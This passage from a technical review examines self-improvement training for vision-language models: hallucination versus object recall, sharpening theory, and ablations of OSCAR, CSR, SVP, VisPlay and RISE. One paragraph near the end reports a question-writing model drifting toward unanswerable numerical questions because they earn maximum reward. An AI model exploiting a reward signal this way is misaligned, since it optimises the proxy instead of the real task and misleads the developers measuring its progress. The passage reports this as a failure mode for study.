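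Lee's test covers only one old model and one prompt, and it counts only objects. At equal recall, the trained models' captions were 1.3 to 1.8 times as long as the shortened ones. The extra words may correctly describe colors and positions, or they may be padding, and recall can't distinguish the two. The result means that much of the score is available without training, but not that training works by making the model stop sooner.

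Other recent studies mostly report hallucination and coverage side by side. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) examined six methods that change how a model generates text without retraining it. For LLaVA-NeXT 7B, CHAIR_S and recall had a correlation of 0.73, so versions that hallucinated less usually also mentioned fewer real objects. Two methods reduced hallucination without lowering recall, but none improved both.

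Giving two models the same token limit is a weak control for caption length, because one can still write much shorter captions than the other. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) used the same maximum length for both models, but its method shortened the average caption from 61 to 30 words and lowered recall from 78% to 70%. The drawback of combining hallucination and recall into one score, as *Exposing Hallucinations To Suppress Them* (2025) does, is that the formula fixes in advance how many invented objects one additional real object offsets.

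Newer models can hallucinate less with only a small loss of recall. *MHSA* (2026), which adjusts attention in Qwen2.5-VL 7B, lowered both CHAIR measures of hallucination by 44% and recall by 3.9% on Flickr30k photographs. On COCO, where the model already hallucinated little, CHAIR_S fell by 14.3% and recall by 2.3%. Neither result comes from preference training, and the comparison doesn't hold coverage constant.

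### When leaving something out is right

A model that can't tell whether a blurred shape is a dog or a bag should probably not call it a dog. Researchers often accept a small loss of coverage for this reason. *Mitigating Image Captioning Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls this loss an acceptable trade-off and suggests that the model has narrowed its focus to what it can support.

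Whether omission is right depends on how likely the object is to be there and on what each kind of mistake costs. Let $p$ be the probability that the object is present, $b$ the benefit of mentioning a real object and $c$ the harm of mentioning an absent one. Mentioning it is worthwhile if

$$p\,b > (1-p)\,c, \qquad \text{that is, if} \quad p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

If a false mention does as much harm as a true one does good, the model should mention anything more likely than not to be present. If it does four times as much harm, the threshold is 80%. For a blind person who asks about obstacles on a path, missing an object may be the worse mistake, and the threshold could be 20%.

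In Lee's data, only 39% to 42% of the kinds of object that LLaVA-1.5 named and a trained model left out were in the image, compared with 73% of all the kinds LLaVA-1.5 named. The omissions were therefore selective, and if leaving out a real object is as bad as naming a false one, they were an improvement on average. But the trained models left out about two real objects for every three false ones.

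Stopping early explains little of the trained models' lost object recall. When Lee lowered the raw score of the end token to make RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR write more, the models recovered only 2% to 9% of the lost recall on COCO images. Almost all of the additional object mentions were repeats.

Answers to yes/no questions suggest that part of the change is a higher threshold for saying that an object is present. RLAIF-V's accuracy on POPE was 3.4 to 5.6 points below the original model's. Lee shifted the original model's answers until it said yes as often as each trained model, and this reproduced the trained models' accuracy to within 0.8 points. Training had changed how readily the models said yes, with little effect on how well they could tell present objects from absent ones.

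Lee also tried to restore the missing objects by adding a sentence for each one that LLaVA-1.5 had named with high confidence, judged by its word probabilities without a separate check against the image. This brought recall to within one point of the original model's. The share of distinct objects that were wrong stayed below the original 26.9%, slightly for CSR (25.8%) and more for RLAIF-V (21.6%), but more than half of the added objects weren't in the image. Lee didn't try asking LLaVA-1.5 a yes/no question about each object, which might select better because Wang and Lai found that its answers to such questions separate real from invented objects well.

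## Where the improvement comes from without a stronger teacher

Leaving objects out explains only part of the improvement. At equal coverage, the CSR model in Lee's test still invented slightly fewer objects than the original LLaVA-1.5, and Han and colleagues cut hallucination by more than two thirds with almost no loss of coverage. Neither method had a stronger teacher. The models may have become better at choosing among answers they could already write, or more confident in answers they already favored. They may also have learned from outside information in the labels.

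### Selecting the better answers

A model's answers to the same prompt vary, and some are more faithful to the image than others. Suppose a share $f$ of them is faithful, and a check passes faithful answers with probability $a$ and unfaithful ones with probability $b$. Among the answers that pass, the odds of faithfulness are

$$\frac{f\,a}{(1-f)\,b} = \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{a}{b}$$

so filtering multiplies the odds by $a/b$. With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.6$, the factor is 1.5. If half of the model's answers are faithful, the odds rise from 1 to 1.5, which means that 60% of the answers that pass are faithful. The filter discards a quarter of all answers to achieve this.

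Filtering can help even when the check is less accurate than the model that writes the answers. Suppose 90% of the answers are faithful, and the check accepts 90% of the faithful ones and rejects 40% of the unfaithful ones. Its verdict is right on only 85% of the answers ($0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.4$), whereas accepting every answer would be right 90% of the time. Filtering still raises the faithful share of the accepted answers to 93%, and a good answer that is wrongly rejected only has to be replaced with another. Even LLaVA-1.5's modest advantage in checking can therefore be useful.

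The same check is more useful for building preference pairs. A pair of one faithful and one unfaithful answer is kept only if the check passes one and rejects the other. If the two verdicts are independent, the check orders the pair correctly with probability $0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.36$ and incorrectly with probability $0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.06$. Six out of seven kept pairs are then labeled correctly, although more than half of all pairs are discarded. DPO can also do more than imitate the answers that passed, because it makes the rejected ones less probable.

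Selection has two limits. It can't produce a description that mentions the dog under the bench if none of the model's descriptions does, however good the check is. And if the model affirms an invented potted plant as readily as a real one, $a$ and $b$ are equal for that error and selection doesn't change the odds.

### Making likely answers more likely

Theoretical work on text models describes self-improvement as "sharpening", a mechanism that Huang and colleagues proposed in 2025. Training concentrates probability on the answers that the model already rates highly. Fu and colleagues extend the analysis from one round to many. Their reward for an answer is its log-probability under the current model, $r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$. Putting this reward into the formula behind DPO gives

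$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. In the earlier broccoli example, the reference model favored the fork answer over the carrots answer by a factor of about 7. One round of sharpening would raise that factor to about 55 without using the photograph. DPO with a correct label had made the model favor the carrots answer by the same factor.

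Fu and colleagues' main theorem concerns the model's most likely answer, $y_T^*(x)$, after $T$ rounds with $n$ pairs each. It limits how often the model still gives that answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. Apart from constants and logarithms, the limit is

$$\frac{L + F_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt{n}}, \qquad L = c^{-1/2}, \qquad F_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\bigl(1+\sqrt{nc}\bigr)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

- $\kappa_0$ measures how unsure the starting model is. It is the average, over all prompts, of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer.
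- $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives its most likely answer for any prompt in any round.
- $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely answer and the runner-up, again for any prompt in any round.

The theorem assumes that $c$ and $\gamma$ are above zero and that the kind of model in training can represent the best solution exactly.

Fu and colleagues conclude that repetition overcomes a poor start, since $F_T$ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds while $L$ remains. Their definitions weaken this conclusion. Because $c$ also covers the starting model, no prompt can contribute more than $1/c$ to the average $\kappa_0$, so $\sqrt{\kappa_0}$ is never larger than $1/\sqrt{c}$. $F_T$ is therefore never larger than $L$, and an unsure starting model also increases $L$.

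The limit is also uninformative for long descriptions. If the most likely description has 100 tokens with an average probability of 0.8, its total probability is about $2 \times 10^{-10}$, and $c$ can't be higher than that. With 120,000 pairs per round, as in OSCAR, $1/\sqrt{nc}$ is then at least about 200, but a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. The theorem is more informative for short answers.

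More fundamentally, the theorem is about confidence rather than truth, so a model that became certain of the fork would count as a success. Sharpening makes a model more accurate only where its most probable answer is usually right, which is also the condition for majority voting to help. That may explain some of the gains on reasoning questions with short answers, but there is little sign that sharpening makes descriptions more accurate. In the VisVM experiments, training on a model's greedy descriptions, which are close to its most probable ones, changed CHAIR_S by at most about one percentage point.

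### Why a model's own answers are good training data

To test whether a stronger model's answers are the best ones to select from, Chen and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 7B on 10,000 descriptions from each of three sources, without preference pairs. The table shows the results on AMBER.

| Training descriptions | Descriptions with a hallucination | Invented share of mentioned objects | Cog |
|---|---|---|---|
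| None | 31.2% | 7.6% | 3.6% |
| Written by Qwen3-VL 8B | 62.7% | 9.2% | 6.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5's own, unselected | 30.6% | 7.5% | 3.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5's own, selected by OSCAR | 15.4% | 4.5% | 1.4% |

Much of the jump to 62.7% probably comes from descriptions mentioning more objects. But the trained model also got worse at POPE's yes/no questions, where description length can't matter, and its scores fell further as the number of training descriptions rose from 2,500 to 10,000.

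Chen and colleagues explain that the stronger model describes details the weaker one can't see, such as a computer mouse near a laptop or a floor lamp in the background. The weaker model learns to write about that kind of detail without learning to see it. In their example, it then invents a poster and a mirror above a fireplace. The rise in Cog, which tracks objects that a scene only suggests, fits this explanation.

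Training on LLaVA-1.5's own unselected descriptions left the model almost unchanged, so the improvement in the last row must come from the selection. Selection raised the odds that a description was free of hallucination from 2.3 to 5.5, a factor of 2.4. To achieve this, a filter that passed 90% of the faithful descriptions would have to pass only 37% of the unfaithful ones. But OSCAR's selection also uses COCO's object lists, so the model's own judgment can't account for all of the improvement. Chen and colleagues don't report coverage for this experiment, so some of the gain may come from leaving objects out.

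Two experiments by Yu and colleagues also suggest that it matters who writes the answers. In the first, hallucination fell much further when both answers in a pair came from the same model than when people had written or corrected the preferred answer, even though Yu and colleagues accept that those answers were of higher quality. In the second, they compared their labels with GPT-4V's. According to Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4V had judged answers from a pool of 12 VLMs. All the rows below are for LLaVA-1.5 7B. The amount of training data is the same within the second test but may differ between the two tests.

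| Source of the answers | Source of the preference | Responses with an invented object | AMBER yes/no accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 54.5% | 73.5% |
| **First test** | | | |
| Other VLMs, with human corrections | People | 28.5% | 76.4% |
| Preferred by people, rejected by LLaVA-1.5 | People's text preferred | 25.7% | 73.3% |
| Both by LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 10.1% | 80.1% |
| **Second test** | | | |
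| Pool of 12 VLMs | GPT-4V | 37.9% | 72.8% |
| Both by LLaVA-1.5 | OmniLMM 12B | 33.0% | 75.2% |
| Both by LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 20.6% | 80.5% |

Human text lowered hallucination but didn't improve yes/no accuracy. Yu and colleagues suspect that the human text adds superficial patterns that let the model tell the two answers apart. Another drawback of the human corrections in the first row is that they fix other models' mistakes. Two thirds of the original answers came from the first LLaVA and a model called Muffin, whose error patterns are almost unrelated to those of LLaVA-1.5.

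In the second test, OmniLMM's labels agreed with human judgments slightly less often than GPT-4V's (90.0% against 92.3%), but training on them worked better. In the 2024 version of the paper, even training on LLaVA-1.5's labels of its own answers lowered the share of responses with an invented object to 39.5%, nearly as much as training on GPT-4V's labels did. The comparison changes both the model that writes the answers and the model that labels them, but GPT-4V is unlikely to be the worse judge, so the advantage probably comes from using the model's own answers.

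Zhou and colleagues offer a possible reason. They took 500 preferred answers from LLaVA-1.5 7B and had GPT-4 turn them into worse ones. The probabilities LLaVA-1.5 assigned to answers separated GPT-4's versions from the preferred answers more clearly than they separated LLaVA-1.5's own rejected answers from them. Making an answer less probable does little to change a model's behavior if the model would almost never have written it anyway. This experiment compares only probabilities, so it doesn't show how much the difference matters for training.

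A stronger teacher can still help. LLaVA-NeXT 34B was the best labeler in both tests, and it improved LLaVA-1.5 most when it judged LLaVA-1.5's own answers. The advantage of training on a model's own text may be specific to hallucination. In Hernandez and colleagues' experiment on question answering, models gained more when they also learned from peer models' answers.

### Outside help in "self" methods

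If a model's own text contains little that is new to it, it matters how much outside information the selection adds. A method can be called self-improvement and still use outside models. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text models, requires only that the loop run without continuing human supervision, and explicitly allows teacher models, verifiers and reward models. By this definition, even improving LLaVA-1.5 with labels from LLaVA-NeXT 34B would count as self-improvement.

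A more useful question is whether the outside help contains information about the training images. SVP, a 2025 method in the table, uses a network that locates objects.

| Method | Outside help | Information about the training images? |
|---|---|---|
| CSR | CLIP scores | Yes |
| OSCAR | COCO object lists | Yes |
| SVP | Boxes from an object-locating network | Yes |
| SIMA | GPT-4's reference answers | Yes, from captions and object coordinates |
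| RLAIF-V, 12B self-labeled | Llama 3, which splits answers into claims | No |
| Han and colleagues' pairs of descriptions | A program that extracts objects and asks about them | No |
| STIC, first stage | Prompts drafted by GPT-4 and filtered by people | No |

People also wrote the prompts, questions or templates in nearly all of these methods. The models' ability to check claims came from earlier supervised training. LLaVA-1.5, for example, had been trained on academic question-answering datasets. Self-feedback can extend that skill from answering questions to writing descriptions.

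A text-only model can help a vision-language model judge answers, even though it adds no information about the image. Yu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to split answers into claims and turn the claims into questions, using 2,000 examples from the 70-billion-parameter version. This model doesn't receive the image, so it can't check a claim such as "there is a dog under the bench". But it replaces one hard judgment with several easier ones, which improved the results even when LLaVA-1.5 labeled its own answers.

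### What the OSCAR ablation attributes to COCO

OSCAR uses two rewards, the model's own sentence check and a gated reward that combines COCO's object lists with the model's quality grade. Chen and colleagues removed these rewards and the tree search one at a time and trained LLaVA-1.5 7B for one round.

| Version | CHAIR_S | POPE F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 49.0% | 85.87% |
| Sentence check, no tree search | 46.7% | 86.01% |
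| Sentence check and tree search | 45.6% | 86.00% |
| Gated reward and tree search | 44.0% | 86.03% |
| Both rewards and tree search | 32.0% | 86.04% |

With tree search, the model's own sentence check lowered CHAIR_S by 3.4 percentage points and the gated reward lowered it by 5.0. Together they lowered it by 17.0 points, about twice the sum of their separate effects, so assigning each a fixed share of the gain makes little sense.

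The two rewards may compensate for each other's weaknesses. If every continuation of a description fails the gate, the gated reward is zero for all of them and can't rank them, but the sentence check still can. The COCO list, in turn, catches errors that LLaVA-1.5 marks as correct. Chen and colleagues didn't test the quality grade without the list, so it's unclear how much of the gated reward's effect comes from COCO.

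The gate is also similar to CHAIR, which looks for unannotated COCO objects in the same way, so training with the gate rewards the model for passing a similar test on other images. This can't fully explain the improvement, because the model also hallucinated less on AMBER, which has its own images and object lists.

The self-check looks stronger in a different baseline, which combined it with beam search, apparently without COCO's lists, and lowered CHAIR_S to 38.4%. The similar version in the ablation only lowered it to 46.7%, though the number of training rounds may differ. Depending on which result is more representative, the check alone lowers CHAIR_S by roughly 2 to 11 points.

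### What the CSR ablation attributes to CLIP

For CSR, Zhou and colleagues tested the model's own sentence probability and the CLIP score separately, and also varied the weight of the CLIP score. They report an average over all benchmarks of 66.6 for the untrained 7B model, 68.5 with the probability alone and 67.5 with CLIP alone. The averages for the other weights can be calculated from the individual scores in the table, after dividing the two MME scores by 16 and 4 and subtracting the CHAIR scores from 100. The same calculation gives the reported 66.6 for the untrained model.

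| Weight of the CLIP score | CHAIR_S | POPE accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.8% | 85.9% | 66.6 |
| 0 (probability alone) | | | 68.5 |
| 0.1 | 40.8% | 86.9% | 69.3 |
| 0.5 | 28.2% | 86.9% | 70.8 |
| 0.9 (CSR) | 21.0% | 87.0% | 72.1 |
| 1 (CLIP alone) | | | 67.5 |

In the ablation, Zhou and colleagues report a slightly higher average of 72.4 for the full method, a gain of 5.8 points. Using the probability alone gained 1.9 points, and using CLIP alone gained 0.9. As in OSCAR, the combination gained far more than the two parts did separately.

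The version that uses only the probability is close to an experimental test of sharpening, because it rewards the model for sentences to which it already assigns high probability. It helped only a little, and part of that gain may reflect a preference for short sentences, since every additional token lowers a sentence's probability.

Raising CLIP's weight from 0.1 to 0.9 halved CHAIR_S, which suggests that most of the fall in hallucination depends on this outside signal. But raising it from 0.9 to 1 removed most of the gain in the average. That change should hardly matter, because the printed formula already gives the probability almost no influence. Either the experiments put the two scores on a different scale, or the versions with a single score differed in some other way.

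Two of the twelve scores in the average are CHAIR scores, which measure hallucination, and they account for more than half of CSR's gain in that average. The ablation is therefore weaker evidence of whether CLIP improved the model's general ability.

### SVP: writing as if the boxes were there

SVP relies on outside information more directly. Giannone, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback-Driven Vision-Language Alignment with Minimal Human Supervision*, use a grounding model, a network that finds the things a text mentions in an image and draws a labeled box around each one. The method starts from 1,000 COCO images without their captions:

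1. The VLM describes the image.
2. The grounding model looks for the things in that description and returns boxes.
3. A program writes the labels and coordinates into the prompt, and the same VLM describes the image again with this extra information.
4. After repeating this 20 times per image, the program scores the new descriptions and keeps the best, for a total of 4,000.
5. The VLM trains on these descriptions with the boxes removed from the prompt.

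The model thus learns to write without the boxes what it previously wrote with them. For a description $z$, the score is roughly

$$S(z) = \log q(z \mid \text{image, prompt, boxes}) - \log p(z \mid \text{image, prompt})$$

where $q$ and $p$ are the VLM's probabilities with and without the boxes. If a description has a log-probability of −12 with the boxes and −15 without them, it scores 3, which means that the boxes made it about 20 times as probable. In an example from Giannone and colleagues, the unaided model writes that a circle is below a rhombus, and the boxes lead it to write "above".

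SVP favors descriptions that are unlikely under the unaided model but likely once the model is given the boxes, which is almost the opposite of sharpening. Giannone and colleagues add that favoring unlikely descriptions doesn't improve the model by itself, and that repeated self-revision without feedback can make the model collapse.

In tests mainly on the LLaVA family, SVP reportedly raised captioning scores by 14% on average and object recall by up to 12%, while reducing hallucination. The rise in recall is important because it can't come from saying less, and because OSCAR, CSR and SIMA all reduced the share of real objects that LLaVA-1.5 7B mentioned.

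Giannone and colleagues describe the grounding model as a way to "elicit latent information" that the VLM already has. The design partly supports this, because the grounding model looks for objects that the VLM itself has named. But the boxes also add the objects' positions and number, as measured by the grounding model. If the VLM had swapped the circle and the rhombus, the correction came from the grounding model, even if the VLM's image encoder had captured their positions correctly.

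### Using existing ability or seeing something new

Training mainly changed what the models wrote and hardly improved their ability to recognize objects, even when the labels contained outside information about the images. If the models had learned to see better, they should also have become better at answering questions about what is in an image. But in OSCAR's ablations, CHAIR_S ranged from 32.0% to 49.0% while POPE F1 stayed between 85.87% and 86.04%. In CSR's ablations, raising the CLIP weight from 0.1 to 0.9 halved CHAIR_S but raised POPE accuracy by only 0.1 points.

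AMBER's yes/no questions, which also cover attributes and relations, leave more room for real improvement. Three rounds of OSCAR raised LLaVA-1.5 7B's accuracy on these questions by 3.6 percentage points. Some of that gain could come from a change in how readily the model answers yes, as Lee found on POPE for other models trained from LLaVA-1.5.

The strongest results without outside information about the images also suggest that models improve by making better use of abilities they already have. OmniLMM and Han and colleagues' models judged single claims that they could already check fairly well, and then learned to write descriptions that would pass those checks. OSCAR's self-check helps less on its own, perhaps because it covers a whole sentence at a time, and LLaVA-1.5 rarely rejects anything in that format. The form of the question may therefore determine how much of a model's ability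 self-feedback can use, and so how much it needs an outside source such as COCO's object lists.

In principle, self-feedback can improve a model beyond its existing ability, because unlabeled images also contain information. VISE uses some of this information through its blurring test. Its training raised the POPE accuracy of Qwen3-VL 2B by one percentage point, a small sign of better recognition.

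There is no comparable sign of improvement in skills that a model lacks. Self-labeled training didn't make OmniLMM's answers about text in images more trustworthy, and Han and colleagues' model still couldn't read the price on the parking meter. In Hernandez and colleagues' experiment, a model did learn to read text, but it had peers that could already read it.

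## How gains change over repeated rounds

If self-feedback mainly helps a model use abilities it already has, the gains should shrink as fewer of those abilities remain unused. Most published runs roughly fit this pattern, with the largest improvement in the first round. In a few runs, scores kept rising steadily, and in others they fell.

The table lists runs with published scores for each round. For RISE, a round here means 20 updates, as in older loops of this kind. The VisPlay rows show unweighted means of seven benchmark scores, because the averages that He and colleagues report don't always match the individual scores.

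| Run | Measure | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSR 7B | CHAIR_S (lower is better) | 48.8 | 26.6 | 23.0 | 21.0 |
| CSR 13B | CHAIR_S | 48.3 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 28.0 |
| OSCAR 7B | CHAIR_S | 49.0 | 32.0 | 28.6 | 27.6 |
| OSCAR 13B | CHAIR_S | 44.8 | 16.4 | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| CSR 7B | MM-Vet | 30.5 | 32.2 | 33.7 | 33.9 |
| CSR 13B | MM-Vet | 35.4 | 37.4 | 37.2 | 37.8 |
| OSCAR 7B | MM-Vet | 32.5 | 32.9 | 33.8 | 34.6 |
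| OSCAR 13B | MM-Vet | 37.6 | 37.4 | 35.6 | 36.5 |
| RISE, Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Average of seven | 48.2 | 51.2 | 51.7 | 52.3 |
| RISE, Qwen3-VL 8B | Average of seven | 53.4 | 55.2 | 56.2 | 57.4 |
| VisPlay, Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Mean of seven | 30.2 | 45.6 | 46.4 | 48.8 |
| VisPlay, Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Mean of seven | 40.4 | 44.0 | 41.0 | 49.9 |
| VisPlay, MiMo-VL 7B | Mean of seven | 52.4 | 50.9 | 53.8 | 51.3 |

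The CSR and OSCAR runs all start from LLaVA-1.5. For both 7B models, about 80% of the three-round drop in CHAIR_S came in the first round. CSR's gains in question answering were even more concentrated in the first round. The 7B model's VizWiz score rose from 50.0 to 54.0 in that round and was 54.1 after the third.

OSCAR's 13B model ended 1.1 points below its starting score on MM-Vet, and its accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions slipped from 71.9% to 70.3% in the second round before recovering to 72.4%. These results contradict Chen and colleagues' claim that OSCAR improves from round to round on all metrics. MM-Vet has only 218 questions, so the loss there amounts to two or three answers and may be noise, but there is no sign that general ability improved.

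There are fewer data points for other methods. In Tan and colleagues' SENA experiments, about two thirds of the three-round drop in hallucination came in the first round. Lu and colleagues report that APASI's MM-Vet score rose by 3.6% between the first round and the third. SHAPE also runs in rounds, but Chen and colleagues' main results for it are final scores.

VisPlay's scores fluctuate too much to show steady learning. The 7B model lost most of its first-round gain in the second round, then rose by nine points in the third. Much of this swing comes from HallusionBench, where its score went from 66.9 to 80.3, then to 67.7, then to 92.3. The model's vision is unlikely to improve that much in one round, but a change in its answer format or in how often it answers yes could move the score that far. On the same benchmark, MiMo-VL fell from 86.7 to 74.6 in the third round.

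### How much of the slowdown is arithmetic

Filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is faithful by $a/b$, the pass rate of faithful answers divided by that of unfaithful ones. Suppose this ratio never changes, and training makes the model write exactly like the answers that passed. After $T$ rounds, the odds are

$$\text{odds}_T = \text{odds}_0 \times \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^T$$

If half of the answers are faithful at the start and the ratio is 5/3, the unfaithful share falls from 50% to 37.5%, then 26.5%, then 17.8% over three rounds. The drops get smaller (12.5, 11.0 and 8.7 points) even though the checker is as useful in the third round as in the first. Gains would therefore slow somewhat even without a plateau.

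A real checker's advantage is likely to shrink because it removes the easy errors first. Suppose 50% of the answers are faithful, and the checker passes 90% of them. Another 30% contain an error that the checker usually detects, so it passes only 30% of these. The remaining 20% contain an error that it cannot detect, so it passes 90% of these, the same rate as for faithful answers.

| Round | Factor, fixed advantage | Unfaithful answers | Factor, shrinking advantage | Unfaithful answers |
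|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 50.0% | | 50.0% |
| 1 | 1.67 | 37.5% | 1.67 | 37.5% |
| 2 | 1.67 | 26.5% | 1.29 | 31.8% |
| 3 | 1.67 | 17.8% | 1.11 | 29.7% |
| Many | 1.67 | near 0% | 1.00 | 28.6% |

As the advantage shrinks, the error rate stops falling at 28.6%. Accepted errors also become more common, rising from 20% to 28.6% of answers, because they replace some of the other errors.

The same conversion turns the CHAIR_S scores into the factor by which each round raised the odds that a caption had no invented object.

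| Run | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSR 7B | 2.63 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| CSR 13B | 1.66 | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| OSCAR 7B | 2.04 | 1.17 | 1.05 |
| OSCAR 13B | 4.14 | 2.32 | 1.48 |

In three of the four runs the factor falls every round, so arithmetic alone does not explain the slowdown. The 7B runs closely resemble the shrinking advantage in the example. OSCAR's 13B model was still improving at a good rate when training stopped. The last step for OSCAR 7B, from 28.6% to 27.6%, amounts to only five captions if the test used 500 images. The first-round factors may also be inflated, at least for OSCAR, because most of its loss of coverage happened in that round, and mentioning fewer objects raises the odds by itself.

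### Why the checker's advantage shrinks

Chen and colleagues describe OSCAR as a virtuous cycle, in which a better model produces better preference data for the next round. This requires the model to get better at labeling descriptions as well as writing them, and there is little evidence that its labeling improved. The 7B model's F1 on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is in an image, was 86.0%, 86.1% and 86.2% after the three rounds. Its descriptions improved much more than its ability to check for objects, so each round left fewer errors for the check to correct.

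Errors that the model both writes and accepts are the hardest to remove. OSCAR's COCO object lists should catch many of these, but they can't help if every continuation the model tries contains the same error, such as a man on a bench who isn't in the image. If the model's own sentence check also accepts the man, nothing in training discourages the model from mentioning him.

The two answers in a pair also become more alike. Zhou and colleagues used CLIP scores to measure how well CSR's preferred and rejected answers matched the image in 500 examples. Both average scores rose over the rounds, and the gap between them narrowed. Zhou and colleagues see this as an advantage because pairs that are harder to tell apart should teach the model more.

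That holds only while the labels stay accurate. Suppose the true scores of two answers differ by 4 points, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The scorer then orders the pair correctly 92% of the time. If the true difference shrinks to 1 point, it orders them correctly only 64% of the time. The average first DPO update would then fall from 84% of full strength to 28%, by the earlier calculation for wrong labels.

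An APASI experiment suggests that one level of difficulty works best. Lu and colleagues varied the share of sentences replaced with false ones and trained the model for one round at each setting. Before training, the model's CHAIR_S was 51.0%.

| Share of sentences replaced | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR_S after one round | 49.2 | 38.1 | 38.1 | 42.4 | 41.3 | 46.4 |

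Pairs with smaller differences generally worked better, down to 20% of sentences replaced. At 10%, the number of sentences to replace rounded to zero for about half of the descriptions, which left no usable contrast. The result supports Zhou and colleagues' argument for subtle pairs, but APASI has a record of which answer was altered, whereas methods that rely on a scorer must detect the difference.

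CSR is also limited by using the same images and prompts in all three rounds. New answers to an old prompt can still contain new mistakes, but the model never has to describe a kind of scene that was missing from the first round. None of these studies isolates the effect of this reuse by comparing old prompts with new ones over several rounds of the same method.

A fixed outside labeler can also limit gains. Lu and colleagues argue that once the trained model approaches the labeler's ability, the labeler has difficulty detecting the small errors that remain. They present APASI, which needs no labeler, as a way around this. But APASI never checks the preferred description, so an error that the model repeats in every round stays in that description.

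### Accuracy can rise while variety falls

Repeated training can also narrow the range of answers a model gives. This narrowing is easy to calculate in Fu and colleagues' account of sharpening because it involves squaring probabilities.

Suppose every question has two plausible answers. On 60% of the questions the model gives the right one 70% of the time, and on the other 40% it does so only 30% of the time.

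| Rounds of sharpening | One answer is right | At least one of eight answers is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 98% |
| 1 | 57% | 90% |
| 2 | 59% | 69% |
| 3 | 60% | 60% |

A test with one answer per question would show steady improvement, even though the model has almost stopped giving the right answer to 40% of the questions. If the right answer never appears among the samples, no later round can select it. Accuracy also can't rise above 60%, the share of questions on which the model favored the right answer from the start.

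Xu and colleagues give a similar explanation for RISE's shrinking gains. A majority vote corrects a solver's occasional mistakes, but it helps less as training moves the solver toward the majority answer. Their scores for Qwen2.5-VL 7B fit this explanation well, with a gain of 3.0 points in the first 20 updates and about 0.5 in each of the next two blocks. The scores for Qwen3-VL 8B fit less well, with gains of 1.8, 1.0 and 1.2 points over the same three periods.

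When a model is trained on its own descriptions, it may lose details it rarely mentions. If it mentions a dog under a bench in only 5% of its descriptions, there is a 60% chance that none of ten samples will include the dog, and no pair built from those samples can then reward mentioning it. In the extreme case, known as model collapse, a model trained repeatedly on its own text stops producing rare content altogether. A single round seems too short to cause this, since training LLaVA-1.5 on its own unselected descriptions left its AMBER scores almost unchanged.

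There is little direct evidence on how variety changes in VLMs. Lee found that models trained with CSR and RLAIF-V mostly repeated themselves when made to write more, which is consistent with a loss of variety, but Lee tested only the finished models. Xu and colleagues track variety during training, but in the questions the model generates rather than in its answers.

### When the questions get worse

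Loops in which the model writes its own questions can fail in another way. VisPlay (He et al.) had the questioner from each round write questions about the same 200 images, and used an outside model, ChatGLM-Flash, to estimate how many of the pseudo-labels were right.

| Questions from | Pseudo-labels that were right | Untrained model's accuracy | Solver's accuracy after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
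| Round 1 | 72% | 39.0% | 49.0% |
| Round 2 | 65% | 37.5% | 47.5% |
| Round 3 | 61% | 36.0% | 45.0% |

VisPlay attributes the fall in label accuracy from 72% to 61% to harder questions. In its examples, the first round asks the solver to count or identify objects, the second to compare them, and the third to reason in several steps. But the untrained model scored only three points lower on the third set than on the first, while label accuracy fell by 11 points even though a better solver produced the later labels. Some of the loss could therefore come from questions that are ambiguous or have no answer in the image, which VisPlay doesn't check for. The paper lists the lack of a reliable way to verify the data as a limitation.

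If each wrong label again cancels out a right one, noisier labels reduce the useful part of the training signal from 44% to 22% of its full strength. The solver still improved in each round on the first set of questions, from 44.0% to 45.5% and then 49.0%.

Some of VisPlay's benchmark scores rose and then fell. Qwen2.5-VL 3B went from 36.2 to 48.6 on MM-Vet in the first round, then dropped to 44.5 in the second and 38.1 in the third. For the 7B model, VisPlay also reports a baseline in which the solver learned from an untrained questioner. The mean of this baseline's seven scores is 46.1, which is higher than the full method's mean after either one or two rounds. The paper prints the baseline's average as 38.3, which makes training the questioner look more useful than it was at that stage.

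Xu and colleagues found that, without controls, their questioner increasingly generated questions about quantities or physical values that can't be determined from a single image. Such questions are an easy source of reward. When asked how much a red bicycle weighs in kilograms, the solver might answer 12 half the time and give various other numbers the rest of the time. The question would then get the maximum difficulty score of 0.5, although nobody could check the answer from the photograph. A sensible question that the solver answers consistently gets almost no reward.

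This also explains the drift toward counting and mathematics, since answers to numerical questions tend to vary more than answers to questions about colors or objects. VisPlay penalizes similar questions about the same image, but this can't prevent the questioner from asking for an estimate about every image.

Xu and colleagues used an outside model to judge the questions and labels. Without RISE's supervisor, the share of samples with a valid question and a correct answer fell below 10% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B and to about 30% for Qwen3-VL 8B. Qwen3-VL still improved, but Qwen2.5-VL ended below its untrained score on six of the seven benchmarks. Its MMMU score rose from 49.7 before training to 52.5 after 40 updates, then dropped to 41.2 after 60.

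### Remedies and their ablations

RISE has the most detailed ablations in this group. The table shows Qwen2.5-VL 7B's average score over seven benchmarks, which was 48.2 before training. The solver also acts as the judge that supervises its training.

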